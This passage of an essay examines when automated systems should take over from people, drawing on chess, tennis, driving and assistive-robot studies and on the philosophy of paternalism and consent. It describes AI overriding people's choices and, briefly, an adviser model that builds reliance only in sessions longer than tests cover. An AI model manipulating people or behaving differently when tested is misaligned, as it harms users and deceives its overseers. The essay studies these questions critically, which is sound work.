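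A hypothetical example shows how much the later moves can matter. Suppose the action signal adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning on the critical move, then loses half a point on each of the next four moves. The attention signal adds 4 points, then gains half a point on each of the next four. The action signal's gain is two and a half times as large on the critical move, but over all five moves it totals 8 points, compared with 6 for the attention signal.

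Poulidis and colleagues call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort and a broken train of thought. One participant, quoted by INSEAD Knowledge, said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." Another cause may be the position, since a strong program's best move may lead to one that doesn't suit the player. The value-aware rule of Narayanan and colleagues would help with unsuitable positions, but it wouldn't increase players' effort.

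These players could ignore the advice, and they always made the move themselves. How far the result applies to takeovers probably depends on when the machine acts. If it replaces a move the player has already entered, the player has done the thinking, so effort should fall less unless they have come to expect a correction. If it moves before the player has decided, they face a position they neither chose nor analysed, and the decline could be worse than with advice. Emergency braking differs from chess in that the driver seldom needs a long plan for what comes next.

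This decline is a transition risk, and a human value function learned from ordinary games does not account for it. If a takeover makes each of the player's next four moves half a point worse, it has to gain 2 points to break even. An AI that ignored the decline and expected a gain of 1.5 points would step in and leave the player worse off.

### Tennis officials and the errors a machine exposes

Professional tennis is a rare case outside the laboratory in which researchers can see what people decided before a machine corrected them. In 2006, tournaments began to let players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. If Hawk-Eye contradicts the officials' call, the call is overturned in front of the whole stadium. The machine's decision replaces the official's without the official asking for it, but this isn't strictly a takeover by prediction,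 because a player has to request the check.

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' initial calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could. This was possible because Hawk-Eye recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players were allowed to challenge calls.

On average, officials did not take less care once a machine could catch their mistakes. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, a difference that could be due to chance.

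The kind of error changed, though. When a ball landed up to 20 millimetres out, officials had wrongly called it "in" about 25% of the time, and that rate rose by 8.6 percentage points. When it landed up to 20 millimetres in, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 points less often. Almog and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to avoid wrong "out" calls because reversing them is more awkward. An "out" call stops the rally, so after overturning it the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and players can dispute that decision too. Within a match, officials also became less likely to repeat the kind of mistake the machine had just exposed, especially after a wrong "out" call.

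The tournaments that allowed challenges were not chosen at random, so other differences could explain part of the shift. Among events that had matches both with and without challenges, the shift was in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. The average also hides a clear decline in accuracy on serves landing within 20 millimetres of the line, where the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%.

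A takeover system could cause a similar shift. If a car steps in when its driver brakes too late but never when they brake too early, the driver may start braking too early to avoid the jolt of a takeover. A model trained on older records would then predict the wrong mistakes.

### Taking over without getting in the way of learning

Someone who never experiences the result of a mistake may not learn to avoid it. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) adds that when a machine quietly corrects a bad input, the person sees a good result and may credit their own action for it. The paper cites work on skill loss among surgeons, pilots and drivers who use automation.

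How much practice a person loses to takeovers depends on how often they happen. A driver brakes thousands of times a year, so an automatic system that brakes once in several years removes hardly any practice. For that driver, relying on the system is a bigger worry than losing skill. A copilot that corrects a learner every few seconds can take away much more practice.

Bragg and Brunskill designed a takeover rule for learners in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020). The rule uses the value gap measured for the action the learner has chosen, assuming an expert acts afterwards.

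Under the rule Srivastava and colleagues describe, the machine leaves the learner alone if the gap is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it takes over with a probability proportional to the gap. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the probability is the gap divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. The machine does not take over when the gap is 1, takes over one time in four when it is 5, and always takes over when it is 20 or more.

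In the braking example, carrying on at Far loses 4 points if a flawless driver acts afterwards, so the machine steps in one time in five. Carrying on at Near loses 95 points, so the machine always steps in there. A learner can therefore discover, without crashing, that carrying on at Far leads to hard braking. This is safe only if the machine can take over at Near.

Under this rule, the harm from learners' practice comes mainly from middling mistakes, which are big enough to notice but not disastrous. With these numbers, the average loss from each mistake above the threshold is gap × (1 − gap/20), or 3.75 points for a 5-point mistake, 5 points for a 10-point mistake and nothing for a 20-point mistake.

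Bragg and Brunskill found that their algorithm, Stochastic Q Bumpers, greatly improved learning while still supporting performance in several tasks, including a complex flight control task. But the learners were simulated and learned by updating Q values, and people may learn quite differently.

*Proximal State Nudging* doesn't assume that people learn this way. It borrows from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky the idea that people learn most from challenges at the edge of their ability. The method gives each state a learnability score:

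learnability = expected reward with help − expected reward without help

The learnability score is low where the learner would do well without help and where even help would make little difference. The machine rates several possible continuations for learnability and task reward, then takes the first action of the best one. It also reduces its share of control where learnability is high. If its usual share is 0.8 and the learnability score, scaled to between 0 and 1, is 0.5, its share drops to 0.4.

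Under shared control, a racing driver who already takes a bend well from the ideal line might end up slightly off that line, with more freedom to work out how to recover. A takeover system could use the same score of how much the learner would gain from practice, and raise its threshold for stepping in where that score is highest.

However, the score measures where help makes a difference, which may not be where practice teaches the most. For example, a beginner flying through a storm would do far better with an expert copilot than alone, so the score would be high, but the beginner might be too overwhelmed to learn anything.

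In Lunar Lander, simulated learners who trained with the method for 300 episodes later flew better alone than those who trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, Reddy and colleagues' copilot, ordinary blended control or no help. Srivastava and colleagues then tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in two simulated driving tasks. Each task had 30 participants: ten practised with the method, ten with blended control and ten alone. Blended control always gave the machine's input a weight of 0.8.

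The racing group drove two laps alone, then two practice laps, then two more alone. The parking group made two attempts alone, then four practice attempts, then four more alone, two of which began from an unfamiliar angle.

| Result for the new method | Compared with blended control | Compared with practising alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in lap time | about five times as large | smaller |
| Gain in smoothness and similarity to an expert | larger | larger |
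| Collisions while practising racing | similarly few | about half as many |
| Gain in parking from an unfamiliar angle | up to seven times as large | larger |
| Collisions while practising parking | more | fewer |

The strong evidence for better parking came mainly from the unfamiliar angle. The multiples are high partly because people learned so little under blended control, and dividing by a small gain gives a large ratio.

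The researchers asked participants to minimise lap time, and those who practised alone improved it most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on speed and neglected other parts of good driving, such as smooth control. Even if so, a learner who cares only about speed and can crash safely in a simulator would still have reason to practise alone. In parking, blended control was significantly safer during practice than the new method. The new method is therefore a compromise between learning and safety, and it was not the best at both in either task.

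These studies lasted about an hour and measured how beginners gain a skill. They didn't test whether experienced people lose one, although the paper's subtitle refers to reducing "skill atrophy". Finding out would require following experienced people for months and regularly testing them with the system off. Srivastava and colleagues also call for longer studies of whether people retain what they learn.

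### How much benefit is left

Crash data for automatic braking already include the effects of some kinds of driver adaptation. PARTS found a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes by comparing drivers who had the system with drivers who didn't. If drivers with the system had become less careful about the car ahead, their extra crashes would have made the reduction smaller. The comparison would not include extra crashes of other kinds, such as running off the road.

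National trends can't show whether partial automation changes how safely people drive. Bissett noted that US road deaths rose from about 1.1 to 1.33 per 100 million vehicle miles between 2013 and 2022, while partial automation was spreading. But many other things changed over that period, and he thinks phones could be the biggest cause.

A simple sum shows what a designer needs to know:

errors prevented = E₀ − E₁ × (1 − m)

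A machine that catches harmful errors can still leave people worse off if they make more such errors when they know it may step in. If it catches 80% of them, people can make up to five times as many as they would without it before they are worse off. If it catches only 10%, an increase of about 11% cancels the benefit.

This difference matters when one system protects against some dangers better than others. Suppose a group of drivers makes 100 errors a year that would each cause a crash with the car ahead, and 50 that would each cause a crash with a pedestrian. The machine catches 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second. The drivers then come to rely on it and make 30% more errors of each kind.

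| Crashes a year | No machine | Machine, same driving | Machine, 30% more errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the car ahead | 100 | 20 | 26 |
| With a pedestrian | 50 | 45 | 58.5 |
| Total | 150 | 65 | 84.5 |

A test on recordings of people driving without the machine would give the figures in the middle column, which show 85 fewer crashes. The real reduction is 65.5, because drivers adapt to the machine and this removes nearly a quarter of the expected benefit. They also hit more pedestrians than they would without it. If hitting a pedestrian does nine times as much harm as hitting the car ahead, the machine does slightly more harm than good.

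The measured results for cars are better than in this invented case. Even pedestrian braking, the weaker system, prevented 9% of the relevant crashes in the PARTS data, so drivers' reliance on it doesn't seem to have cancelled its benefit.

Adaptation can also increase the benefit, as it did in tennis. Before players could challenge calls, officials made about 13.9 wrong calls for every 100 balls within 100 millimetres of the line. If officials had not changed their behaviour, challenges would have left 10.2 wrong calls uncorrected. Only 9.0 remained, because officials made fewer mistakes. Almog and colleagues calculate that this justifies spending 32% more on the system than a forecast based on the old behaviour would, if all wrong calls are equally harmful and correcting them costs nothing. But officials also made more wrong "in" calls. If one of those does more than about four times as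 much harm as a wrong "out" call, the forecast overstates the benefit.

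## Whether a takeover wrongs the person it helps

A machine can prevent an error and still wrong the person who was about to make it. If a friend takes the pen out of someone's hand and fixes their letter, the letter may get better, but the writer can fairly object that it was theirs to write. People usually make this objection to takeovers in the name of autonomy, a word that covers at least four things:

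- feeling in control
- affecting the outcome, so that the result would have been different if the person had acted differently
- having the right to decide, so that others should leave the matter to the person even if they decide badly
- keeping the ability to set and pursue one's own aims over months and years.

A patient under anaesthetic doesn't feel in control or affect the operation, but still has the right to decide what the surgeons may do. A gambler who loses the rent every month freely exercises the right to make their own decisions, but becomes less and less able to pursue any other aim.

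Researchers often measure one of these and call it autonomy. McMahan and colleagues asked their Lunar Lander pilots how in control they felt, but measured autonomy separately, by asking how much the pilots believed their inputs affected the craft's path. That question concerns the outcome, not the right to decide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, separates what happens to someone on one occasion from what happens to their abilities. If an assistant presses a person into a political view that isn't theirs, the person is disempowered in that situation, even if they can think as well as ever the next day.

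### The argument for taking over

The best case for takeovers is that they serve autonomy:

1. The person wants a certain outcome.
2. Their next action would set that outcome back.
3. The AI knows this and would do better.
4. The takeover is brief and leaves everything else to the person.

The takeover therefore helps the person get what they want, and so serves their autonomy.

This fits the driver who is looking at a phone as their car approaches a stopped car. Four other cases test it better. A drowsy driver is drifting off the road. A chess player is about to make a sound queen sacrifice, which the machine classifies as a blunder. Someone with a hand tremor eats with a robotic arm that steadies their movements. A dieter who set a food-ordering app to block cake orders in the evenings is now trying to order cake.

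### When the outcome isn't all the person wants

A thought experiment casts doubt on the claim that the person wants a certain outcome. A human and an AI play chess as one team. The human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI makes all the other moves, and the human has told it to put winning above everything else. If the human's queen moves are much weaker than the AI's, the AI can win more often by boxing the queen in, so that the human has almost no moves to choose from after rolling a six. The human can still make any legal move with the queen. Most people would put up with a boxed-in queen if it came about in normal play, but would mind if their partner had arranged it.

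One reply is that the dilemma arises only because the human gave the wrong instruction. They wanted to take part as well as win, so an AI that pursued their goals would give up some wins to keep the queen free. Suppose the team wins 90% of its games with the queen boxed in and 80% with it free. The AI should then leave the queen free if the human values a real part in the game more than a 10-percentage-point better chance of winning.

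This is a good reply, and it amounts to giving takeovers a cost. But someone has to find out how large that cost is for each person, and people are unlikely to know their own. The reply also treats the right to decide as one more preference, which seems wrong. A citizen who barely cares about an election, and would give up their vote for a few dollars, still has as much right to vote as anyone else.

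The human could also bargain by deliberately playing bad queen moves whenever the AI leaves them too little to do. The AI would then have to give up some control or play entirely without the queen, its strongest piece. Drivers can more simply threaten to switch the system off.

The thought experiment matters for takeovers because an AI that can take over only a few times can still choose which positions it leaves the player in. Under the rule of Narayanan and colleagues, the AI picks the move after which this player can expect the best result. The move could lead to a position the player understands well, or to one where there is little left to get wrong. A player who wanted an interesting game would welcome the first and resent the second, though both count equally toward the score.

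### The worth of one's own mistakes

Even someone who wants the outcome may have reason to make the mistake. A player can learn from losing a game, and people often find out what they want by choosing badly. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people develop judgement only by choosing, and that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs no ability except imitation.

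How much a takeover wrongs the person depends on the mistake it prevents. A driver who hits the accelerator instead of the brake didn't choose to do so, and can't learn from the mistake if the crash is fatal. A chess player who loses after choosing a risky plan has made their own decision and can learn from the loss.

A tremor is the clearest case of a movement that isn't a choice. The person has decided to lift the spoon, and a robotic arm that cancels the shaking helps them do it, so it would be odd to call this interference. (If the arm filters their movements continuously, this is shared control and not strictly a takeover.) It becomes interference when the arm also decides what they eat. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a feeding study in which one fully automatic setting chose the bite of food.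 A participant said this setting was the fastest and easiest but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

A designer needs to know whether the machine is correcting how someone carries out a choice or the choice itself. Correcting how they carry it out is much easier to defend, but it can still go too far for a person who is trying to learn the skill or who takes pride in managing without help.

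### Overruling someone who was right

Suppose a chess system takes over from 100 players and is right 95 times. The other five players had each worked out a good move, and the system played something else. Their complaint is just as strong even though the system helped 95 players and has an excellent record when measured in points.

The complaint is stronger if the system's errors always fall on the same people. Suppose 95% of ordinary players' queen giveaways are blunders, but only 10% of a certain master's are. A system that applies the general rate to this master will be wrong about nine in ten of the master's queen giveaways. The player with the sound sacrifice is in this position, and cannot show the system during the game that this case is different.

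In a study by Javdani and colleagues, a feeding robot located each bite of food with a camera and sometimes got the position slightly wrong. Users saw the error and tried to correct the fork, but the assistance kept moving it back to the wrong place. Some managed to correct it anyway. The researchers suggest that the robot should detect such a struggle and reduce its help. This is sensible, because persistent resistance is evidence that the person knows something. Likewise, if a driver keeps pulling on the wheel against the machine, the machine should lower its estimate that the driver is making a mistake.

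A machine that was never wrong would still need authority to act. Even a financial adviser who is certain that a client is about to choose a bad pension may not move the client's money without permission. Knowing better is a good reason to warn the client, but acting in the client's place requires a further justification, such as the client's consent or inability to decide.

### How much a few takeovers can decide

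The last premise equates a brief takeover with a small one, which is false in chess. In Keren's simulations, a single well-timed engine move raised a weak player's average score from 0.51 to about 0.7. One move is only 2.5% of the player's moves if each side plays 40.

The share of steps a machine controls can be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose a machine takes over on 1% of steps, at random, and any takeover could change the situation permanently. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one takeover is 63%.

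Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, makes a related point about an AI that can only give advice. The paper uses a standard bound. If outside influence changes what happens at each step by at most κ, measured as a difference in probability, and the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, then

largest possible change in total value = κ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, the total value can't exceed 100. An influence of 1% per step gives a bound of 0.01 × 10,000, which is also 100. So a guarantee that the influence is never more than 1% per step doesn't rule out losing everything. Such a loss would be extreme, and the bound doesn't make it likely. But a limit per step offers much less protection than it seems to.

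Influence can also grow. In Oberman's model, the share of behaviour that follows the advice changes each round:

new share = (1 − δ) × old share + η × (1 − old share)

η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If the share starts at 10%, with η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, it passes 60% within ten rounds and levels off at 83%. In one worked example, an adviser rewarded for approval never tries to build reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16, so a test with short sessions would miss the behaviour. The model doesn't apply directly to takeovers, because they don't need the person to comply. However, a driver who never overrides a takeover may become more willing to leave the next decision to the car, and a limit fixed on the day of purchase doesn't adjust for that change.

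A better test than the takeover's length is whether it leaves the person able to do more or less than they could have done without it. A few seconds of machine steering pass this test if they save a drowsy driver from a fatal crash, because the driver lives to make other choices. A single machine move in a chess game may fail it by ruining the player's ten-move plan.

### Soft and hard paternalism

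Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Mill opposed it for adults of sound mind. In his view, society may use force against someone to prevent harm to others, but the person's own good isn't a sufficient reason.

A drowsy driver may kill a cyclist, so a car that steers back into its lane also protects other people, and Mill's principle allows that. This justification doesn't apply to the chess sacrifice or the cake, which put nobody else at risk.

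Mill also discussed a case that closely resembles a takeover, in which someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them. Mill wrote that an officer may seize them and turn them back without infringing their liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and they don't desire to fall into the river. If the danger is possible but not certain, the officer should warn them and let them decide. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly, a description that fits a driver absorbed in a phone well.

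Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism permits interference only when the harmful act isn't substantially voluntary, for example because the person doesn't know about the danger or isn't in control of themselves. It also permits a brief interference to find out whether the act is voluntary. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is fully voluntary.

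Soft paternalism supports a takeover from the drowsy driver, who isn't choosing to leave the road. It supports only asking the chess player for confirmation. The program could hold the move for a few seconds and ask whether the player really means to give up the queen. Once the player confirms, the soft paternalist has no further reason to interfere. This delay does little harm in chess, but a car doing 30 metres per second travels 90 metres during a three-second question.

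Soft paternalism is easy to abuse, though. A designer could reason that nobody in their right mind would give up a queen, conclude that every such move is involuntary, and so treat every bad choice as a slip, which is hard paternalism in practice. To avoid this, the designer needs evidence that an act is involuntary that doesn't depend on how bad the act looks. Closed eyes or a failure to respond to a loud warning would count, but a chess engine's low evaluation of a move would not.

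Gerald Dworkin defended a limited form of hard paternalism in *Paternalism* (1972). He argued that rational people would accept some restrictions as a kind of insurance against their own foolish decisions, especially when those decisions are dangerous and irreversible. He put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere, and held that society must use an alternative that achieves the same end without restricting liberty if one exists, even at considerable expense. On this view, a car might be justified in stopping a sober, alert driver from racing a train to a level crossing. The view gives no support to stopping a chess player's sacrifice, since the player can start another game.

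All three writers were thinking of interference by people, usually lawmakers. *Positive Alignment* (2026), on AI designed to help people flourish, cites Mill and Dworkin and asks when such a system may resist what a user says they want for their longer-term good. It also asks who has the standing to define that good, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. A chess website would have little standing to decide on its own that its users should avoid wild sacrifices. A driver's own instruction to the car has far more authority than a decision like that.

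### Consent given in advance

The dieter gave such an instruction on Sunday. The app's refusal is still a takeover, because the dieter isn't asking for it now. Dworkin's 1972 essay includes the classic example of Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast before the ship passes the Sirens and to ignore any later order to release him.

The account of autonomy in Dworkin's later book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) supports holding the dieter to Sunday's instruction. The book describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. Someone who wants cake but wishes they didn't has reflected in this way, and a refusal helps them act on the desire they endorse.

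However, people are entitled to change their minds. By Friday evening the dieter may have given up the diet, or it may be their daughter's birthday. The app can't distinguish these cases from a craving, because the order looks the same. A delay can help. If the dieter can cancel the block but the change takes effect only after an hour, most cravings will have passed by then, while a real change of mind will remain. This makes the block less strict but leaves the decision with the dieter. The right length of delay depends on how long the temptation lasts. An hour's delay would not have helped Odysseus if his ship took longer than that to pass the Sirens.

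Advance consent also covers only what the person could foresee. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which people use their autonomy to agree to a system that later limits it in areas far from the original one. A driver who accepted automatic braking when buying a car hasn't agreed to a software update that blocks lane changes. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots, argues that if a system has steered a person toward a decision, their agreement isn't meaningful consent, however well informed they are. If the food app had nagged the dieter for weeks to turn the block on, Sunday's instruction would carry less weight.

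These objections are strongest against broad agreements with vague consequences. They are fairly weak when a person consents to a specific takeover that they understand and have perhaps tried out, and can withdraw that consent when they aren't in a crisis. Many takeovers rest on weaker consent. For example, some drivers don't know that their car can brake by itself until it does.

### What people report about control

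In several experiments, people have reported how help from a machine feels. The Lunar Lander pilots in McMahan and colleagues' study thought their inputs mattered about as much with interventional assistance as without it. They also found the game easier and felt more in control with this assistance than with a copilot that was active at every step.

The conflict between help and felt control is clearer with robot arms. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, people used a joystick to line up a fork with one of three bites of food. The study compared four conditions: no help, help that waited until the robot could predict with confidence which bite the person wanted, help that began at once and moved the fork toward all the likely bites, and full automation. Among the 22 people analyzed, felt control dropped at each step from no help to full automation, and each drop was statistically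 significant.

People felt less in control with the early help but still ranked it above the later, lighter help. They also succeeded more often with the early help than with the lighter help or on their own. However, they didn't rank the early help significantly above controlling the arm alone, and they tended to rank their own control above full automation, although full automation was faster. One participant wrote that it "made me feel inadequate".

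Preferences leaned the other way in an easier task, in which ten people with experience in robotics used a robot arm to pick up objects from a table. They were faster with the early help, and knew it, but felt less in control and tended to prefer the lighter help. The preference wasn't statistically significant in so small a group. One of them said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The results probably differ because lining up a fork with a two-way joystick is tedious and hard, so people doing that task had less control worth keeping.

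Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, varied the amount of help more finely. Their 24 participants guided a robotic arm toward a can while the machine did 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the steering, without being told how much. Afterwards they rated statements such as whether the arm moved "as if it was obeying my will". Ratings fell as the machine's share rose, while the arm's path became shorter and more direct. Across the trials, felt control had a correlation of 0.52 with path length, so feeling in control conflicted only partly with taking an efficient path. On some trials with a lot of help, people reached the can by a nearly perfect path and still gave ratings above neutral.

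The researchers also proposed a measure that a robot could take while it works, the angle between the movement a person asks for and the movement the arm makes. If someone pushes straight ahead and the machine steers at a right angle, the arm moves 18 degrees off the person's line when the machine's share is 25% and 45 degrees off when it is 50%. Larger angles went with lower ratings. This fits a leading theory in psychology that people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected.

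Neither group of participants represents the people who need such arms. Those in the feeding study were all able-bodied, and Collier and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to people with disabilities. They cite an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Those participants used much less effort when the robot was fully automatic but were more satisfied, on average, when they controlled it by hand.

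### Why ratings can't settle the question of right

Ratings like these are useful for estimating the cost of a takeover. They can't show whether the machine had any business taking over.

A designer could raise the ratings by hiding the takeovers. If the machine replaced a player's inputs so smoothly that the player did not notice at the time, the player would report full control, and would have an additional complaint on finding out later. The Lunar Lander ratings could reflect such unnoticed takeovers, since the pilots did not know which system they had. The angle proposed by Collier and colleagues can also miss a loss of control, because it is zero whenever the machine does what the person asked for, even if the machine would have ignored any other request.

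Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, explain why people can so easily be wrong when they feel that they caused a result. The brain predicts the result of an action, and if the prediction matches what happens, the person feels that they caused it. This feeling is usually accurate because few things in ordinary life arrange such matches on purpose, but an AI could.

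A person's contentment also doesn't show whether a takeover wrongs them. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes hypothetical people who let a vastly more intelligent AI decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and who are glad to be free of the effort. It calls them "happy slaves", yet they would rate the AI highly. Low ratings are likewise weak evidence that a takeover wronged someone. A drowsy driver may be furious at a car that pulls them back into the lane, and feel no control at all for two seconds, without having been wronged.

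### Can an AI that does what people want reduce their agency?

Takeovers might add up to a loss for the person even if each one passes every test. Mitelut and colleagues make a similar argument about AI systems far more intelligent than people. They criticize "intent alignment", the aim of building AI that does what people intend. They define agency as having valuable goals to choose from in the future and the means to reach them. They argue that it will be easier for an AI that seeks people's approval to simplify what people want than to satisfy complicated wants. The AI may therefore narrow people's goals without lying or planning to gain power.

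They illustrate this with a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. Random outside events raise and lower how much the person likes each action. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. When an AI is added, it recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation makes the person like that action slightly more. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet the person ends up choosing only one action.

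A rough calculation shows how such a small push can decide the outcome. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 mostly cancel out and typically add up to about 100, while pushes of 0.005 that always go in the same direction add up to 50. Since the AI keeps favouring whichever action is already ahead, that is enough to keep that action ahead. The narrowing still happened, but more slowly, when the AI relied only on the person's original values and never updated them.

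The simulation assumes that recommendations change what people like, so it can't show how often this happens in real life. The four actions gave equal rewards at the start, and the simulated person collected more reward with the AI than without it, so they didn't end up worse off by their own score. The loss matters only if having options matters apart from the reward they bring, which is the view Mitelut and colleagues set out to defend.

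As a remedy, they propose that the AI score its effect on people's future options separately from the task, with a penalty whenever a goal becomes less valuable or harder to reach. They intend this to stop large gains in some goals from justifying the complete loss of others. As written, however, the formula applies the penalty by multiplying the value a goal has left, so the penalty has no effect when a goal is lost completely. Suppose a person has three goals worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 and destroys another. The total rises from 30 to 35 with or without the penalty, so the AI would go ahead. Applying the penalty to the amount lost would fix this.

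The main objection, from the chess team, is that if people want to keep their options, an AI that does what they want will preserve them, so a separate term is unnecessary. Mitelut and colleagues answer that people often don't notice when they lose options, so they won't mark the AI down for it. That is a good answer for an AI that learns from people's approval. It is weaker for an AI that pursues what people would want if they understood what was happening, but nobody has a reliable way to build one.

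They concede other objections more readily. In practice, nobody can work out how every action affects everyone's future options, so they suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a rough checklist. They also accept that people constantly trade freedom for safety and convenience, but ask who would have the authority to make that trade for everybody.

Mitelut and colleagues say that their argument isn't about building safe self-driving cars. A system that brakes once in several years is unlikely to change what its driver wants, but frequent takeovers could. Suppose a chess program replaces most of a player's sacrifices because most of them fail, and the player stops trying them. The program then has records of a player who almost never sacrifices, so it becomes more likely to treat the next attempt as a slip and replace it. Each takeover may have been right by the score, but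 the player has lost a style of play without deciding to give it up.

### Leaving more of the choice to the person

Dworkin's principle favours the least restrictive method that works, so warnings come first when there is time for them. When there isn't, or when people ignore them, a designer still has options less restrictive than replacing the person's action.

One option is to let people set the amount of help. In the second part of their study, Collier and colleagues gave participants a dial that ran from no help to full automation and told them that speed didn't matter. Participants kept the dial close to full automation on 20% of the 192 trials and turned the help off on 5%. But on 54% of trials the dial stayed at or near its starting value of 50%, and on two thirds participants didn't touch it after the task began. The researchers suspect that the starting value influenced people and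 that adjusting a dial while steering was too much work. So even when people have the right to set the amount of help, whoever chooses the starting value will often determine how much they get.

An assistant could also protect people's options without trying to guess their goals. Du and colleagues (2021) trained an assistant to increase the number of future situations a person can reach. McMahan and colleagues note that this method usually performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because it doesn't help with anything in particular. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends the approach to many people at once, also without forming beliefs about what they want. Protecting options would suit the chess player, because the assistant would have no reason to judge the sacrifice, but it would suit the dieter badly, because they asked for fewer options.

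A third design narrows the choice and leaves the final pick to the person. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,600 people who played 16,000 rounds of a firefighting game. The map was a grid of 100 forest tiles, some of them burning. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random. An AI trained on the game rated every burning tile, and the system faded out tiles whose ratings were too low, so that players couldn't select them.

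The rule puts the AI's ratings on a scale where the best available action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then keeps every action that satisfies

rating ≥ 1 − ε

apart from a small random boost to all but the top-rated action. If five tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.91, 0.6 and 0, an ε of 0.1 leaves the player with three of them. When ε is 1 the player can choose any tile, and when it is 0 the AI has in effect taken over.

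Players did best with ε at roughly 0.1. They scored 29.65% better than people playing without the system, losing roughly 30% fewer tiles to the fire. They also scored 2.31% better than the AI playing alone, although the AI was far better than unaided players. So on average, people picked better options from the AI's short list than the one it ranked first. A takeover system that always substituted the top-ranked option would have lost that improvement.

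This is strong evidence that leaving people a choice can improve the outcome, though it comes from a single simple game. It is weaker evidence that narrowing their options respects their autonomy. Straitouri and colleagues call ε the level of human agency, but they use an algorithm to search for the value that gives the highest score, so players get only as much choice as helps the score. The study didn't report how much control players felt they had.

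Narrowing also restricts people on every turn, while a takeover system may not intervene for hours. A chess player limited to the engine's three top-ranked moves would still choose every move, but could never play a good sacrifice that the engine ranked too low. If the engine instead took over twice a game, the player would choose freely almost all the time but might lose the move they cared about most. A compromise would be to fade the rejected moves but let the player choose one after confirming it. That would allow the sacrifice but probably reduce the gain in score, because the system of Straitouri and colleagues works partly by not asking people to judge when the AI is right.

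## Who has the last word and who is responsible

If people can cancel any takeover, some will cancel ones that would have saved them, because the panic or inattention that makes someone need a takeover can also make them cancel it. Letting people override the machine freely therefore tends to work worst when the machine is most useful. But if they can't override it, nobody corrects the machine when it is wrong.

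Which danger is greater depends on how well people use the override. Suppose a system makes 100 takeovers, of which 90 are justified and ten are false. Drivers cancel 27 of the justified takeovers and eight of the false ones. The override does more good than harm if

8 × harm of a false takeover > 27 × gain from a justified one

A false takeover would have to do about 3.4 times as much harm as a justified one prevents. Needless braking rarely does that much harm, but a command that points an aircraft at the ground can. If drivers cancelled only nine of the justified takeovers, the required ratio would fall to about 1.1.

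### Between a free veto and none

One compromise is to let the person overrule the system by pushing harder. UN Regulation 79, on steering, limits the force a driver needs to overrule a lane correction to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The driver can cancel the correction with a firm pull on the wheel but not with a loose grip. But force is a poor sign of good judgement. A driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake will probably press harder when the car doesn't slow down, and flooring the accelerator can cancel emergency braking.

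A delay can filter out startled reactions. The system might respond to the driver's opposing input only if the driver keeps it up for half a second. A car braking hard from 15 metres per second travels about another six metres in that time, which is acceptable if the braking was needless and the road behind is clear. Longer delays suit slower decisions, such as the dieter's cake order.

A stricter design blocks overrides in the last second before a predicted crash. Few people can reassess a situation that fast, so a cancellation at that point is more likely to be a reflex than a decision. But the driver then can't stop the system from braking for a wall that isn't there. The block is easiest to defend when the machine's action is short and limited. If the machine can repeat the action every few seconds, the driver could be unable to override it for minutes.

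An off switch lets people stop a machine that keeps making the same mistake, but it also removes protection they may need later. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes trucks whose emergency braking reacts to cars joining the motorway close in front. Some drivers switch the system off at these junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that pauses the system for a set time, after which it comes back on with a signal.

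### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had several ways to override its automatic trim system, MCAS, and two aircraft still crashed. Boeing built MCAS to give the control column the feel that regulations require, not to correct pilots' mistakes. The FAA (2020) explains in its review of the aircraft that the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In unusual conditions, such as flying close to a stall, these engines made the column feel lighter than regulations allow. When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

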